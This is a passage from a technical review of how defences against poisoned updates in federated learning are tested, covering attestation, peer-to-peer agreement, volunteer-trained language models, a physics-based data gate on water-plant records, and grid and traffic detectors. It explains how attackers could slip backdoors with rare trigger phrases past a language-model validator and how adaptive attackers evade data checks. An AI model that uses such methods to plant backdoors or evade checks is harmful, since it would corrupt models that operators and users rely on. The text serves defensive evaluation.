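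The test network did not use protected management frames, a Wi-Fi feature that blocks forged disconnection messages. Turning it on should stop an impostor from disconnecting clients this way, but the impostor could still wait for a client to lose its connection or crash.

### Sentinel, a defence tested under attack

*Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents Sentinel, which checks how a client trained instead of comparing its update with other clients' updates. Sentinel adds monitoring code to the training program. A protected part of the processor records which steps the program took and whether anything tampered with important values, such as the gradients. It signs this record together with a number the server issues for that round, so a client cannot reuse an old record. The server accepts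 an update only if the record matches the expected program.

In the attack tests, a server and three Raspberry Pi 5s simulated 100 clients. The attackers either redirected the program to a malicious optimiser or replaced the finished update. The table gives the success rates of the resulting backdoors on uneven CIFAR-10 data.

| Defence | Redirected program | Replaced update |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 38.5% | 67.8% |
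| Krum | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| FLTrust | 28.3% | 26.5% |
| Sentinel | 0% | 0% |

Sentinel looks for these kinds of tampering, but an attacker could instead leave the program alone and mislabel the data before training starts. Sentinel makes the loaded dataset read-only, which does not ensure that its labels are correct. Zhang and colleagues say that Sentinel does not directly defend against attacks through a device's sensors. A fairer test would include ordinary label flipping, as well as honest clients running a slightly different software version, whose records the server might reject.

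The paper does not state how many of the 100 clients were malicious. It reports 88.5% accuracy for Krum on CIFAR-10 under an untargeted attack, almost 20 points above any other defence under the same attack. This figure is probably an error.

The overhead measurements come from real Raspberry Pi 5s. Sentinel lengthened training by about 9% to 20%, and the server needed less than 7 milliseconds to check a record. Sentinel added less than 1% to memory use, but training the image model MobileNet took between 1.0 and 1.5 GB even without it. A Pi 3 has only 1 GB, so a federation of Pi 3s would lose honest clients, and a test on newer boards would not reveal this loss.

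### Training without a central server

In peer-to-peer training, a malicious device can equivocate, meaning it sends different updates to different neighbours. *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions* (2026) describes a defence called DFL-C, in which the devices exchange messages until all the honest ones agree on the same set of updates. No version of an equivocator's update can get enough matching confirmations to enter the set. Each device then weights the agreed updates by trust scores, which depend on how close an update is to the others and how steady the sender's updates have been.

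The guarantee requires fewer than a third of the devices to be malicious. With three malicious devices among ten, the agreed set contains at least seven updates, so honest updates are always the majority.

DFL-C penalises late devices less than equivocators. An equivocator's trust score drops to zero at once, while a late device loses a fifth of its remaining score for each round it misses. After five missed rounds it still has about a third of its original score, and it can earn back the rest. The devices also agree on how long to wait before the next round by sorting their proposed delays and taking, for example, the seventh smallest of ten. Three devices that propose very long delays therefore cannot hold up the others.

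One test compared DFL-C with an earlier peer-to-peer defence, BALANCE, on ten devices with very uneven FashionMNIST data. Under label flipping, DFL-C reached 68.3% accuracy. BALANCE averaged 55%, with individual devices ranging from 35% to 69%. DFL-C probably did better partly because it had access to more data, since each device using BALANCE received updates from only five neighbours.

The models in the attack tests ran on machines with graphics processors, where one training session took 3 to 10 seconds. The paper also reports tests of a different model on Raspberry Pi 4s, where a round took one to four hours. Reaching agreement took tens of seconds at most, so training time was the main obstacle. The paper leaves adaptive attacks to future work. A tester could start with an attacker that behaves well until its trust score is high.

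### Language models trained on volunteers' machines

Some groups now train language models over the internet on computers that other people own. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that two earlier projects, INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, admitted only approved participants. Anyone with at least eight NVIDIA B200 processors could join the training of Covenant-72B itself, a model with 72 billion parameters.

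A program called a validator decides which contributions count. It uses Gauntlet, a scoring system that *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) introduced and tried in a live run with a model of 1.2 billion parameters. The validator applies a participant's update to the model and measures how much the loss falls on two small samples, one of text the participant was supposed to train on and one of other text. If the loss falls from 2.50 to 2.48 on the assigned text but only to 2.49 on the other text, the participant has probably trained on the assigned text. If the loss falls more on the other text, the participant may have copied someone else's update and receives a negative score. The validator tests only some participants each round, so it also keeps a long-term ranking. It rescales updates relative to their median length so that no single update can dominate.

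These checks should catch copying and broken machines, but they are weaker against a backdoor. An attacker could train honestly on the assigned text and add examples with a rare trigger phrase, which would hardly affect the loss on ordinary text. Rescaling, like norm clipping, does not stop an attack spread over many rounds. Participants also upload their updates to storage that all the others can read, so an attacker can see honest updates. Chen and colleagues consider such access unrealistic for phones.

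Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. Open participation evidently did not ruin the model, but the MMLU score would not show whether it had a backdoor.

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) split a model of 8.6 billion parameters into seven stages, and each volunteer's machine held only one. Over 40 days, 330 machines contributed, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures. A central service verified the software of machines that wanted to join, but this check alone cannot stop owners from changing the program later. Splitting the model also lets a malicious machine corrupt the intermediate results it passes to the next stage, and rules for combining updates do not inspect those results.

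In smaller experiments, training suffered only when fewer than about 85% of machines took part in averaging. This measures tolerance of missing machines, not malicious ones. To measure tolerance of malicious machines, an operator could run a small copy of the system with planted attackers, where some copy updates, some enlarge them and some train the model to respond to a hidden trigger.

### What platforms and operators offer

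Chen and colleagues surveyed 14 software platforms for federated learning. All listed at least one privacy technique, but 11 listed no poisoning defence. IBM FL offered Krum, while FedScope and Flower offered Krum and Bulyan, a related rule. Of the eight platforms the survey describes as suitable for real deployment, only IBM FL and FedScope had a poisoning defence.

The survey lists Flower only as a simulator, but Wong and colleagues and Sabo and colleagues both ran it on real devices. An operator should therefore check the documentation and code of the version it plans to use. Even if that version includes Krum, Krum may not stop backdoors, since it did worse than the plain mean against every backdoor in the Sentinel tests.

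Outsiders can see less of large commercial systems. Banerjee and colleagues note that Google has published the client code of its federated platform but keeps the server code private. Outsiders therefore cannot read the server code to see which updates it rejects.

### From simulation to a live system

Each stage of testing should add conditions that the previous one left out, and some results should stop the work before the next stage.

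| Stage | What it adds | Results that should stop the work |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Many attacks and repeated runs | The weakest attacker defeats the defence, or accuracy without an attack is too low |
| Replay of measured timings | Late and lost clients | The defence rejects slow honest clients much more often than fast ones, or dropouts push the attackers' share above the defence's limit |
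| Small testbed | Memory, heat, radio links and the real software | Devices fail during a full-length run, an impostor gets in, or the attack does clearly more damage than in the replay |
| Shadow run | The real clients and their data | The defence keeps rejecting the same honest clients, or cannot finish before the next round |

A library such as the one by González and colleagues can handle the first stage. For the replay, the tester records training times, upload times and disconnections on real devices for several hours, so that the records include the effects of heat. The simulator should draw from these records instead of using an average for each type of device. If slow devices hold different data from fast ones in the real system, they should in the replay too.

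The tester should repeat attacks from the replay on the testbed to compare the results directly. The testbed should also use the same kind of network as the real system, because a wired testbed cannot show what happens when several clients lose their Wi-Fi connection at once.

In a shadow run, the live system keeps its usual aggregation rule. The server also applies the new defence to the same updates, records which clients it would have rejected and discards the result. A defence that flags 2% of the 1,000 clients in a round would reject 20. Random rejections would do little harm, but rejecting the same hospitals or phone models every time would remove their data from training. The tester can add simulated malicious updates to the shadow copy without putting users at risk.

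A shadow run requires a server that can read individual updates, so it does not work with ordinary secure aggregation. It also cannot reveal harm that builds up over many rounds, because the clients train from the live model rather than the one the defence would have produced. The operator can look for such harm by first using the defence to train a separate model with a small group of clients.

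## Testing on records from control systems: a water treatment example

Testers can't attack a working waterworks to test a defence, so they use recordings of attacks on scaled-down plants. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses such recordings to test a defence against data poisoning. In the paper's scenario, several water plants jointly train an intrusion detector. The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses sensor readings and then reconstructs them. It learns from normal operation and raises an alarm when its reconstruction error is unusually large. An intruder who controls one plant mixes recordings of a planned attack into that plant's training data. The shared detector learns to reconstruct the attack well, so it raises no alarm when the real attack comes.

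### The four records

| Record | Source | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| SWaT | Physical testbed: a six-stage water treatment plant | 51 sensors and actuators, 7 normal days and 4 with attacks |
| WADI | Physical testbed: a water distribution network | 127 channels, 14 normal days and 2 with attacks |
| BATADAL | Simulation of a city's distribution network | 7 tanks and 11 pumps, hourly readings for a year, 14 attacks |
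| HAI | Physical turbine, boiler and water-treatment rigs joined by a simulator | Mostly heat and power processes |

Actuators are the devices the control system operates, such as pumps and valves. The Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD) built the first two testbeds. According to Goh, Adepu and colleagues, SWaT is a small version of a real plant, filters five gallons of water a minute and ran non-stop for 11 days. Shin, Lee and colleagues describe the rigs and simulator behind HAI in *HAI 1.0*.

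Sources differ on how many attacks the *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* record contains. SUTD's SWaT page lists 41 launched attacks, while Nijsse and colleagues count 36 and group the labelled readings into 35 continuous segments. Two papers that report the share of SWaT attacks detected may therefore be using different totals.

The records also need preparation, or a poisoning test may measure damage to a detector that already hardly works. Between SWaT's normal and attack recordings, the chemical sensors drifted by up to 18 standard deviations, which Nijsse and colleagues attribute to used-up reagents and fouled probes. When the data included these sensors and the scaling code had a fault, the unpoisoned detector had an F1 score of 0.27 out of 1. Removing the sensors and correcting the fault raised the score to 0.756.

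### Checking training data against physics

The defence refuses clients whose training data break physical relations that hold in normal operation. One such relation is conservation of mass. In a tank with cross-section $A$, the water level $L$ follows

$$A\,\frac{dL}{dt}=Q_{\text{in}}-Q_{\text{out}},$$

where $Q_{\text{in}}$ and $Q_{\text{out}}$ are the flows in and out. Over an interval $\Delta t$ of five seconds, the level should therefore change by about $(Q_{\text{in}}-Q_{\text{out}})\,\Delta t/A$. The software does not need the plant's drawings. It estimates the coefficients by regression on clean data, and keeps a relation only if it explains enough of the variation in the level.

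The other type of relation links an actuator to a flow meter. A running pump should pass roughly its usual flow, and a stopped pump should pass none. The software skips readings taken while the pump is switching on or off.

Real readings never fit exactly, so each relation $j$ has a tolerance. If $r_j$ is the difference between the measured and predicted values, the tolerance is

$$\varepsilon_j=1.5\times\text{the 99.9th percentile of }|r_j|\text{ on clean data}.$$

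A row, meaning all the readings at one moment, breaks the rules if it exceeds the tolerance of at least one relation. The server admits a client only if at most 1% of its rows break the rules.

Suppose water flows into a tank at 2.7 m³ per hour and none flows out. If the tank's cross-section is 1.5 m², the level should rise by 2.5 mm every five seconds. If 99.9% of the errors on clean data are below 2 mm, the tolerance is 3 mm. In one recorded SWaT attack, the intruder made a level reading fall by 1 mm a second while the meters showed the tank filling. In this example, the reading would fall by 5 mm over five seconds instead of rising by 2.5 mm. The error of 7.5 mm exceeds the tolerance, so the row breaks the rule. A client with 4,734 rows, the number in the SWaT test, is refused if more than 47 of them break the rule.

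The check would also miss an intruder who froze the level reading. The error would be only 2.5 mm per row, which is within the tolerance, but the real level would rise by 1.8 m in an hour. A tester could look for this weakness by checking the same relation over longer intervals.

### How the test was set up

Nijsse and colleagues split the normal SWaT recording by time. They used the first 30% to find the relations and set their tolerances. They used another 15% to set the detector's alarm threshold and 5% as the trusted data that FLTrust needs, and gave the remaining 50% to ten clients in consecutive blocks.

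Splitting by time matters because the detector processes windows of ten successive rows, and neighbouring windows share nine of them. If the tester assigned windows at random, almost every window used to set the alarm threshold would have a near-copy in the training data. The threshold would then be too low, and the detector would raise too many false alarms on new data.

Three of the ten clients were malicious. They poisoned a quarter of their rows and sampled those rows often enough to make up half of each training batch. Some replayed recorded attacks, and others fabricated data, for example by shifting the actuator readings by five minutes. After this shift, each channel looks normal on its own, but the pump readings no longer match the flows.

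The researchers combined the clients' updates by seven aggregation rules and compared five conditions:

| Condition | Clients in training |
|---|---|
| Clean | All ten, all honest |
| Honest-only | The seven honest clients |
| Naive attack | Seven honest and three malicious, no check |
| Adapted attack | The same, but the attackers adjust their data to obey the relations |
| Gated | The adapted attack, with the server refusing clients that break the 1% rule |

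The honest-only condition separates the harm caused by poisoning from the effect of losing three clients' data, as in the hospital study of robust aggregation. The main SWaT experiment used 20 random seeds, each with a new choice of malicious clients, target attacks and starting parameters.

The adapted attacker knows every relation and tolerance. It leaves the pump and valve readings unchanged and makes up to 30 passes over the other readings, changing them as little as possible, until fewer than 0.5% of its rows break a rule. If 30 passes are not enough, it submits the data anyway and the server rejects it.

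The test also includes a plant where the method should fail. HAI's boiler and turbine have few switching actuators and no tank-like balance, so the software found no actuator relations and only three weak balances. The server then admitted every batch, including the fabricated ones. This shows that the defence depends on physical relations and does not detect fabricated data through some unnoticed shortcut.

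### Damage that the F1 score did not show

Nijsse and colleagues measured recall on the targeted attacks, the share of time steps in those attacks that the detector flags. In a three-seed comparison under plain averaging, four kinds of poisoned data lowered this recall by 6.0 to 8.6 points. The overall F1 score did not fall. In the 20-seed experiment with replayed attacks, F1 was 0.771 with only honest clients and 0.773 with the poisoned data.

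The SWaT record is part of the reason. One attack lasted ten hours and takes up about 7,200 of the 10,931 attack rows. A detector that found this attack and missed the other 34 would still have a recall of 66% over the whole record. Making the detector miss a few short attacks therefore hardly changes its overall recall.

Another overall score, the area under the precision–recall curve, did give a small warning. It does not depend on the alarm threshold, and it fell from 0.797 to 0.780, a drop of more than three times its standard deviation between seeds. An operator could notice such a drop only by comparing the model with an unpoisoned one.

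Even with only honest clients, the detector was poor at finding the targeted attacks, flagging 19.8% of their time steps, compared with 71.5% for the other attacks. Poisoning reduced the 19.8% to 13.3%, a drop of about a third. The result shows that poisoning can weaken this detector further, but it is less informative about how poisoning would affect a detector that finds most attacks.

The researchers also took the poison from the same recordings they used to measure recall. A real intruder could rehearse an attack but would not reproduce exactly the same readings, so the damage may be smaller in practice. A tester could instead poison with one recording of an attack and measure recall on another recording of the same type of attack.

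### What aggregation rules and the data check each stop

The table gives results from the three-seed comparison on SWaT, without the data check.

| Rule | Poisoned updates admitted | Targeted recall lost, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 100% | 6.0 to 8.6 |
| Median | 100% | 4.2 to 6.2 |
| Norm clipping | 100% | 2.7 to 6.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 34% | 1.4 to 5.3 |
| FLTrust | 8% to 11% | 1.4 to 2.0 |
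| Krum | 0% | 9.2 |

Krum lost the most recall even though it admitted no malicious update. The honest client's update it chose happened to produce a detector that was worse on the targeted attacks. The loss was the same under every kind of poisoned data, which supports this explanation. The size of the loss is uncertain, though, because Krum lost a point or more in only three seeds of the 20-seed experiment. The test had to measure recall to detect the loss, and count rejected attackers to show that malicious updates didn't cause it.

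The trimmed mean dropped 20% of the values from each end although 30% of the clients were malicious, so the test did not meet the condition in the proof for the trimmed mean. Dropping 30% from each end would be a fairer test.

The data check rejected all of these poisoned batches. But it admitted every attacker who trained on honest data and then altered the update, because it does not examine updates. Against those attackers, plain averaging lost 7.1 points when they reversed the signs of their updates and 8.8 when they enlarged them. FLTrust lost at most 1.5 points in any of the four update attacks. An operator therefore needs both a data check and a robust aggregation rule.

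### How much damage the gate removed

Let $R$ be recall on the targeted attacks. The removal ratio is the share of the naive attack's damage that the defence prevents:

$$\text{removal}=1-\frac{R_{\text{honest-only}}-R_{\text{gated}}}{R_{\text{honest-only}}-R_{\text{naive}}}.$$

Under plain averaging, recall for replayed attacks was 19.8% with honest clients only, 13.3% under the naive attack and 18.6% with the gate. The naive attack lowered recall by 6.5 percentage points, and the gate cut that loss to 1.2 points, a reduction of 82%.

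The ratio is unstable when the attack does little damage, because the denominator is close to zero. Nijsse and colleagues therefore used only seeds in which the naive attack lowered the score by at least one point. For plain averaging, this left 11 of the 20 seeds, with an average loss of 11.7 points, which overstates the typical damage because the average over all 20 seeds was 6.5. Choosing seeds by the result of the naive attack could also favour the defence, because some of the low scores may be due to chance and would not recur in a second run. Under plain averaging this bias appears to be small, as the ratio is 82% with or without the selection.

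The researchers tested two sets of relations. The table gives the results for replayed attacks, pooled over five aggregation rules. The software counts an attack as detected if more than 1% of its rows break a relation.

| Relations | SWaT attacks detected | Adapted batches admitted | Damage removed by adapting alone | Damage removed with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 12 of 35 | 51 of 60 | 48% | 58% |
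| Nine | 20 of 35 | 38 of 60 | 55% | 78% |

The 95% interval for the 78% runs from 57% to 97%. Much of the protection comes from forcing the attacker to alter its data, which weakens the poison. Refusing clients adds a further 23 points with nine relations, but no statistically significant protection with five.

The 78% figure excludes two of the seven rules, FoolsGold and Krum. Under FoolsGold, poisoning did 10.6 points of damage in the seeds with measurable damage, and the gate removed only 5% of it, with an interval from −53% to 53%. Under Krum, there was no poisoning damage for the gate to remove.

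A more serious concern is that the researchers tuned the defence on an attack in the test. Their original settings produced five relations, which missed the ten-hour attack. They openly report that they then loosened the settings, and the software found four more relations, for a total of nine. One of the new relations fails in 89% of that attack's rows. The result for the original five is therefore better evidence of how the gate would perform at a plant whose attacks nobody has seen yet.

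The evidence that the gate reduces damage comes from SWaT alone. On WADI, the naive attack never lowered targeted recall by as much as a point, so the gate had no damage to reduce. The software also found no reliable tank balances in WADI, which has unmetered consumers, and detected only 3 of 14 attacks. On BATADAL, all six adapted batches got past the gate.

The number of detected attacks can also overstate the protection. An attack that breaks a relation in 2% of its rows counts as detected. But if the attack's rows make up a quarter of a client's data, they add only 0.5% to the client's violation rate. Honest rows add about 0.3%, so the client's total is about 0.8%, below the 1% limit.

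### Stronger attackers to try

The adapted attacker follows the general procedure for adaptive attacks, but it is fairly crude. In one adjusted batch, a flow meter read −62 m³ per hour. Checking that each sensor stays within its normal range would catch that batch, and a more careful attacker would include the range among its constraints. The attacker also looks for the smallest change that satisfies the relations, when it could look for the most damaging one. Nijsse and colleagues did not test this stronger attack.

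Testers could also try an attacker that uses the 1% allowance of 47 rows. These rows cover almost four minutes of an unaltered attack, and the 34 shorter SWaT attacks last about nine minutes on average. The attacker could train on the rows repeatedly, unless the server also checks how often a client uses each one.

The workable range for the limit is narrow. Raising it to 2% admitted nearly all the adapted batches, and lowering it to 0.5% rejected an honest client whose data broke the rules in 0.51% of rows. At 1%, the server rejected none of 25 honest clients across SWaT, WADI and BATADAL, but with so few clients, the true rate of false rejections could still be as high as 11% at 95% confidence.

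### The cost of proving that the data comply

Plant operators don't want to show their readings to the server, so Nijsse and colleagues built a zero-knowledge proof of compliance. The client commits to 1,024 rows by sending a short cryptographic fingerprint. The server then picks 32 of the rows at random, and the client proves that at most one of them breaks a relation.

| Measure | Result on a laptop-class processor |
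|---|---|
| Time to create the proof | 12.0 seconds |
| Peak memory | 3.8 GB |
| Time to check it | 0.29 seconds |
| Size | 806 bytes |
| Honest batches accepted | 98.5% |
| Unadapted attacks rejected | 99.8% |

This overhead is acceptable for a plant with an ordinary computer that trains once a day, but it is large compared with the time needed to train this small detector. A run of 25 rounds took 17 seconds, and a client that proved compliance in every round would spend five minutes on proofs.

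The proof's rule is much looser than the 1% limit in the damage tests. If 2% of a batch's rows break a relation, there is about an 87% chance that at most one of 32 random rows does, which is few enough to pass. At 5%, the chance is still about half. Most of the adapted batches that the full check refused must have had between 1% and 2% bad rows, because a 2% limit admitted nearly all of them. The proof would usually accept such batches, so the 78% figure does not apply to the private version of the defence.

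Checking all 1,024 rows would close this gap. If time and memory keep growing as they did between 16 and 32 rows, one proof would take about six minutes and use 90 GB of memory or more. The client could split it into smaller proofs to save memory.

A larger gap is that nothing ties the update to the data the client committed. A malicious client can prove that one batch is honest and then train on another. Proofs that cover the training still require too much computation. Nijsse and colleagues suggest that the server could instead repeat the training for a few randomly chosen rounds, which would require clients to reveal those batches. Combining the proof with Sentinel, which monitors the training program but doesn't check whether the data is true, might work, but only if the protected hardware also confirms that the program loaded the committed batch.

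### Ten clients from one plant

Each of the ten SWaT clients holds about six and a half hours of a single plant's record. The clients share the same tanks, pumps and sensors, so one set of relations fits them all. This resembles a utility with several sites of identical design. In a federation of different plants, honest updates would differ more, which would probably weaken the median and Krum.

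Each plant would also need its own relations, and somebody would have to supply clean data to find them. An intruder who already controls a plant at that stage could supply data that produce loose tolerances or no relations at all. A test on several plants should include this attack. It should also compare the shared detector with one that each plant trains alone, because a plant that gains little from the federation can avoid the risk by staying out.

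### Scoring faults in anomaly detection

Many papers on SWaT and WADI use a scoring method called point adjustment. If a detector flags any moment of an attack, the method counts every moment of that attack as detected. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) explains the reasoning, which is that an operator who receives one alert will examine the rest of the incident. That justifies counting the attack as found, but point adjustment also inflates precision, because one lucky alarm counts as hundreds of correct ones while each false alarm still counts once.

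Suppose attacks make up 12% of a record, each lasts 300 time steps, and a detector flags 1% of all time steps at random. The detector has a 95% chance of flagging at least one step of any given attack. Its F1 score is about 0.94 with point adjustment and about 0.02 without it.

*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) showed that random scores could match the best published methods in this way. Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Position* (2024). GDN and Anomaly Transformer are deep neural networks. PCA is a simple linear method that reconstructs each row from 30 combinations of the sensors.

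| Detector | SWaT, adjusted F1 | SWaT, plain F1 | WADI, adjusted F1 | WADI, plain F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.963 | 0.218 | 0.783 | 0.101 |
| Anomaly Transformer | 0.941 | 0.765 | 0.560 | 0.209 |
| GDN | 0.866 | 0.810 | 0.767 | 0.347 |
| PCA | 0.895 | 0.833 | 0.621 | 0.501 |

Random guessing ranked first on both records with point adjustment and last without it. Its score on SWaT without the adjustment, 0.218, is about what a detector would get by flagging every time step. *DARTs* (2025) still reports all its results on SWaT and WADI with point adjustment.

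Point adjustment would also hide poisoning. If an unpoisoned detector flags 20 of an attack's 100 time steps and a poisoned one flags only one, plain recall falls from 20% to 1%, but adjusted recall is 100% in both cases. Nijsse and colleagues avoid this by counting time steps without adjustment. They also set the alarm threshold on clean data, whereas Sarfraz and colleagues followed earlier papers in choosing the threshold that scored best on the test data, which an operator could not do.

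Newer scores have replaced point adjustment in part of the field, and Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested whether random detectors could exploit them. On 250 series, a single random run rarely came within 10% of the best real detector's score. The results changed when the tester reported only the best of several random runs:

| Score | One run | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
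| Affiliation F1, which rewards alarms near an attack | 11% of series | 60% | 98% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 2% | 5% | 8% |

Repeated attempts do little to inflate the area under the precision–recall curve, because a random detector's precision stays near the share of anomalies in the record. Lyu recommends precision–recall scores and asks testers to state how many runs they made. A random detector scores about 0.12 on SWaT, higher than on most of these series, so a tester should report that baseline next to the result.

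Scores also depend on the choice of record and channels. Some papers use only 112 of WADI's 127 sensors, and on that subset PCA's plain F1 score rose from 0.50 to 0.66. According to SUTD's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* page, a later release removed readings from periods when the plant was unstable. Sarfraz and colleagues say that researchers should stop using SWaT as a benchmark because it is flawed and unreliable. The evidence for the physics-based gate comes from SWaT, so the test needs repeating on another plant with well-metered tanks.

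Scores that count time steps also do not measure how quickly an alarm comes. Milasheuski, Baraldi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tradeoffs of On-Device Generative Models in Federated Predictive Maintenance Systems*, point out that F1 is calculated as if each time step were a separate decision, although a late alarm may be useless. They add a score that penalises late detection more than false alarms. For a poisoning test, the tester could report whether each targeted attack raised an alarm, how long the alarm took, and how many false alarms the operator would see. The threshold in the SWaT test, set at the 99.5th percentile of errors on clean data, would flag about 86 normal time steps a day.

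## What has been tested in power grids, sensor networks and other physical systems

An attacker can send false readings to a running power grid or corrupt the training of the model meant to detect them. These attacks need different tests, although both involve false data and papers often treat them together.

| | False readings | Poisoned training |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | Measurements or commands in the running system | Training data or updates |
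| When the harm occurs | At once | When the operator uses the model |
| What a defence must do | Recognise or reject the false values | Keep corrupted updates out of the model |
| What a test needs | Attacks on a running, simulated or recorded system | Malicious clients during training |

### Why a good detector can still be easy to poison

Grid operators already check whether their meters agree. Suppose two meters on the same line both read 100 MW. If an attacker raises one to 120, each meter is 10 away from the average of 110, and the check raises an alarm. If the attacker raises both to 120, the meters agree and the check finds nothing. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, give the general form of this second attack. The readings are $z=Hx+e$, where $x$ is the state of the grid, $H$ describes how the meters depend on it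 and $e$ is noise. An attacker who adds $Hc$ to the readings makes the state look like $x+c$ without increasing the disagreement between meters.

Machine-learning detectors look for other signs of such attacks. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Clustered Federated Learning for Generalizable FDIA Detection in Smart Grids*, trained one with 100 clients on the IEEE 118-bus system, a standard simulated grid with 118 connection points. A fifth of the samples contained false readings, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be 80% accurate. Their detector was 95.7% accurate, compared with 93.2% for FedAvg, and a version with intermediate servers reached 96.3%.

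All the clients were honest, so these figures say nothing about poisoning. The aggregation rule may even make poisoning easier. According to the paper's text, a client whose model $w_k$ lies far from the average $\tilde w$ gets less weight, but the printed formula gives it more:

$$\eta_k=\frac{\|w_k-\tilde w\|}{\sum_j\|w_j-\tilde w\|}.$$

Suppose 99 honest clients send nearly the same model and one attacker sends a model at distance $D$ from it. The average moves $0.01D$ towards the attacker, which leaves the attacker $0.99D$ from the average and each honest client $0.01D$ from it. The honest clients' distances also add up to $0.99D$, so weighting by distance gives the attacker half the total weight, compared with 1% under a plain mean. Code that followed this formula could detect false readings well when all clients are honest and still fail against a single poisoner. If the code follows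 the text instead, it reduces the influence of distant models but not that of an attacker who stays close to the average.

### Power grids and meters

Other grid studies also focus on false readings. *Federated Learning Based Distributed Localization of False Data Injection Attacks* (Keçeci, 2023) describes a detector that locates the falsified part of the grid by combining the links between neighbouring buses (connection points) with patterns over time. The test used simulated grids of 57, 118 and 300 buses with real electricity demand.

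*Resilient Control of Networked Microgrids using Vertical Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports real-time testbed experiments on microgrids, which are small local grids. Federated training produced controllers for the inverters that connect sources such as batteries and solar panels to the microgrids. The attacker then altered the inverters' voltage settings 20, 70 and 120 seconds into a run, and the controllers returned the voltages to the desired range. Without the controllers, the inverters lost stability when the attacker lowered the settings of all the voltage-setting inverters together. The attacker did not interfere with the training, so these results apply to attacks on running equipment.

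There is less evidence on poisoned training. *Data Poisoning* (2024) reviews a test in which altering records of demand, temperature or both worsened forecasts of electricity demand, even with detectors in place. It also describes a federated forecaster that received poisoned updates from some clients, and a defence that groups similar updates to find the poisoned ones. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids* (2026) extends work on malicious participants to connected microgrids.

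Electricity demand forecasting would be a good task for measuring the physical harm an attack causes. If a town needs 50 MW and a poisoned model forecasts 48, the operator has to find 2 MW at short notice. If the poisoned forecast is wrong only on the coldest evenings, its average error over the year could still be small, so the tester should also report the largest shortfall.

### Intrusion detection for connected devices

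*WeiDetect* (Sameera K. M., Vinod P. and colleagues, 2025) tested poisoning attacks on a detector that classifies network traffic. It divided recorded traffic unevenly among 20 clients, three of them malicious. The malicious clients altered some of their training examples from one traffic class so that the current model misclassified them.

On a dataset of Tor, VPN and ordinary traffic, attackers who altered 10% of their examples of one class cut the undefended model's recall on that class from 76.1% to 3.6%. With WeiDetect, recall was 74.6%. The attack lowered the overall F1 score from 89.8% to 76.0% without a defence, to 84.9% with FLAME and to 87.0% with WeiDetect. When the attackers altered half their examples of the class, recall with WeiDetect was still 67.6%.

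WeiDetect scores each client's model on the server's own validation data, fits a Weibull distribution (a flexible curve) to the scores and converts each score $V$ into

$$F(V)=1-e^{-(V/\lambda)^\beta}.$$

The server keeps a fixed number of clients with the highest values of $F$. Because $F$ always rises with the validation score $V$, these are the clients with the highest validation scores, and the curve has no effect on the choice. The good results are therefore evidence for using trusted validation data. A fair comparison would include a server that ranks clients by validation score without fitting a curve.

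Rare classes are harder to protect this way. Tor traffic makes up about 1% of the record, so a model that missed all of it would lose only about one point if the score weights classes by size. The validation data also contain only examples that a model classified correctly with over 90% confidence, and poisoning may show up first on harder examples.

In *SecureDyn-FL*, Soomro, Rehman and colleagues (2026) used traffic from nine commercial devices infected with botnet software, again with 20 clients. Their defence groups updates statistically and looks for clients whose updates lie far from their group or change suddenly between rounds. When half the clients were malicious and the data was uneven, the defence raised accuracy on the attacked class from 1.5% to 99.5%.

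Soomro and colleagues' defence must rely on extra information, because no robust aggregation rule can guarantee protection when half the clients are malicious. One part of their paper describes training the defence on updates already labelled as honest or malicious. If those examples resemble the attacks in the test, the 99.5% result may not carry over to new attacks. Their threat model excludes adaptive attacks and collusion, although they say the defence can detect adaptive poisoning.

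Some of the attacks Soomro and colleagues used were too weak to test any defence. When attackers mislabelled harmless traffic, the plain mean was 97.4% accurate and SecureDyn-FL 96.7%. Enlarged updates were a better test, because they left the plain mean 45.1% accurate and SecureDyn-FL 97.1%. The paper's graphs show SecureDyn-FL learning faster than rival systems, but Soomro and colleagues drew the rivals' curves from published final accuracies instead of measuring them.

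Traffic statistics are also of little use for detecting false sensor values. Hoque and colleagues tested a detector on real traffic in IEC-104, a protocol for controlling grids, without giving it the values inside the messages. It caught 87% to 98% of attacks that changed the structure of the traffic, but only 11% to 35% of those that manipulated values. It raised false alarms in 2.4% of two-minute windows, or about 17 a day. Successfully protecting a traffic classifier from poisoning therefore does not show that a false tank level or voltage in a plant would be detected.

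### Data centres: harm in dollars and kilowatt-hours

In *Adaptive Federated Learning to Optimize Integrated Flows in Cyber-Physical Data Centers*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) tested both types of attack on one simulated system. Five data centres train neural networks to predict their best operating decisions, such as how many servers to run and how much cooling to use. A utility adds up the centres' predicted power use and schedules generators, batteries and electricity imports for the next day.

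In the false-data test, one site's reported power was wrong by the same amount all day. An error of 1,000 kW raised the cost of the schedule by up to 8.6%, or about $6,000 on a daily cost of $70,000. It also left an imbalance of up to 24,000 kWh between supply and demand, which is the 1,000 kW error added up over 24 hours.

These figures are extreme because no site's true power use exceeded 400 kW, so a simple upper limit would reject the false value. An error of 100 kW would be harder to notice. It would cause an imbalance of 2,400 kWh and, if cost grows in proportion, add about $600.

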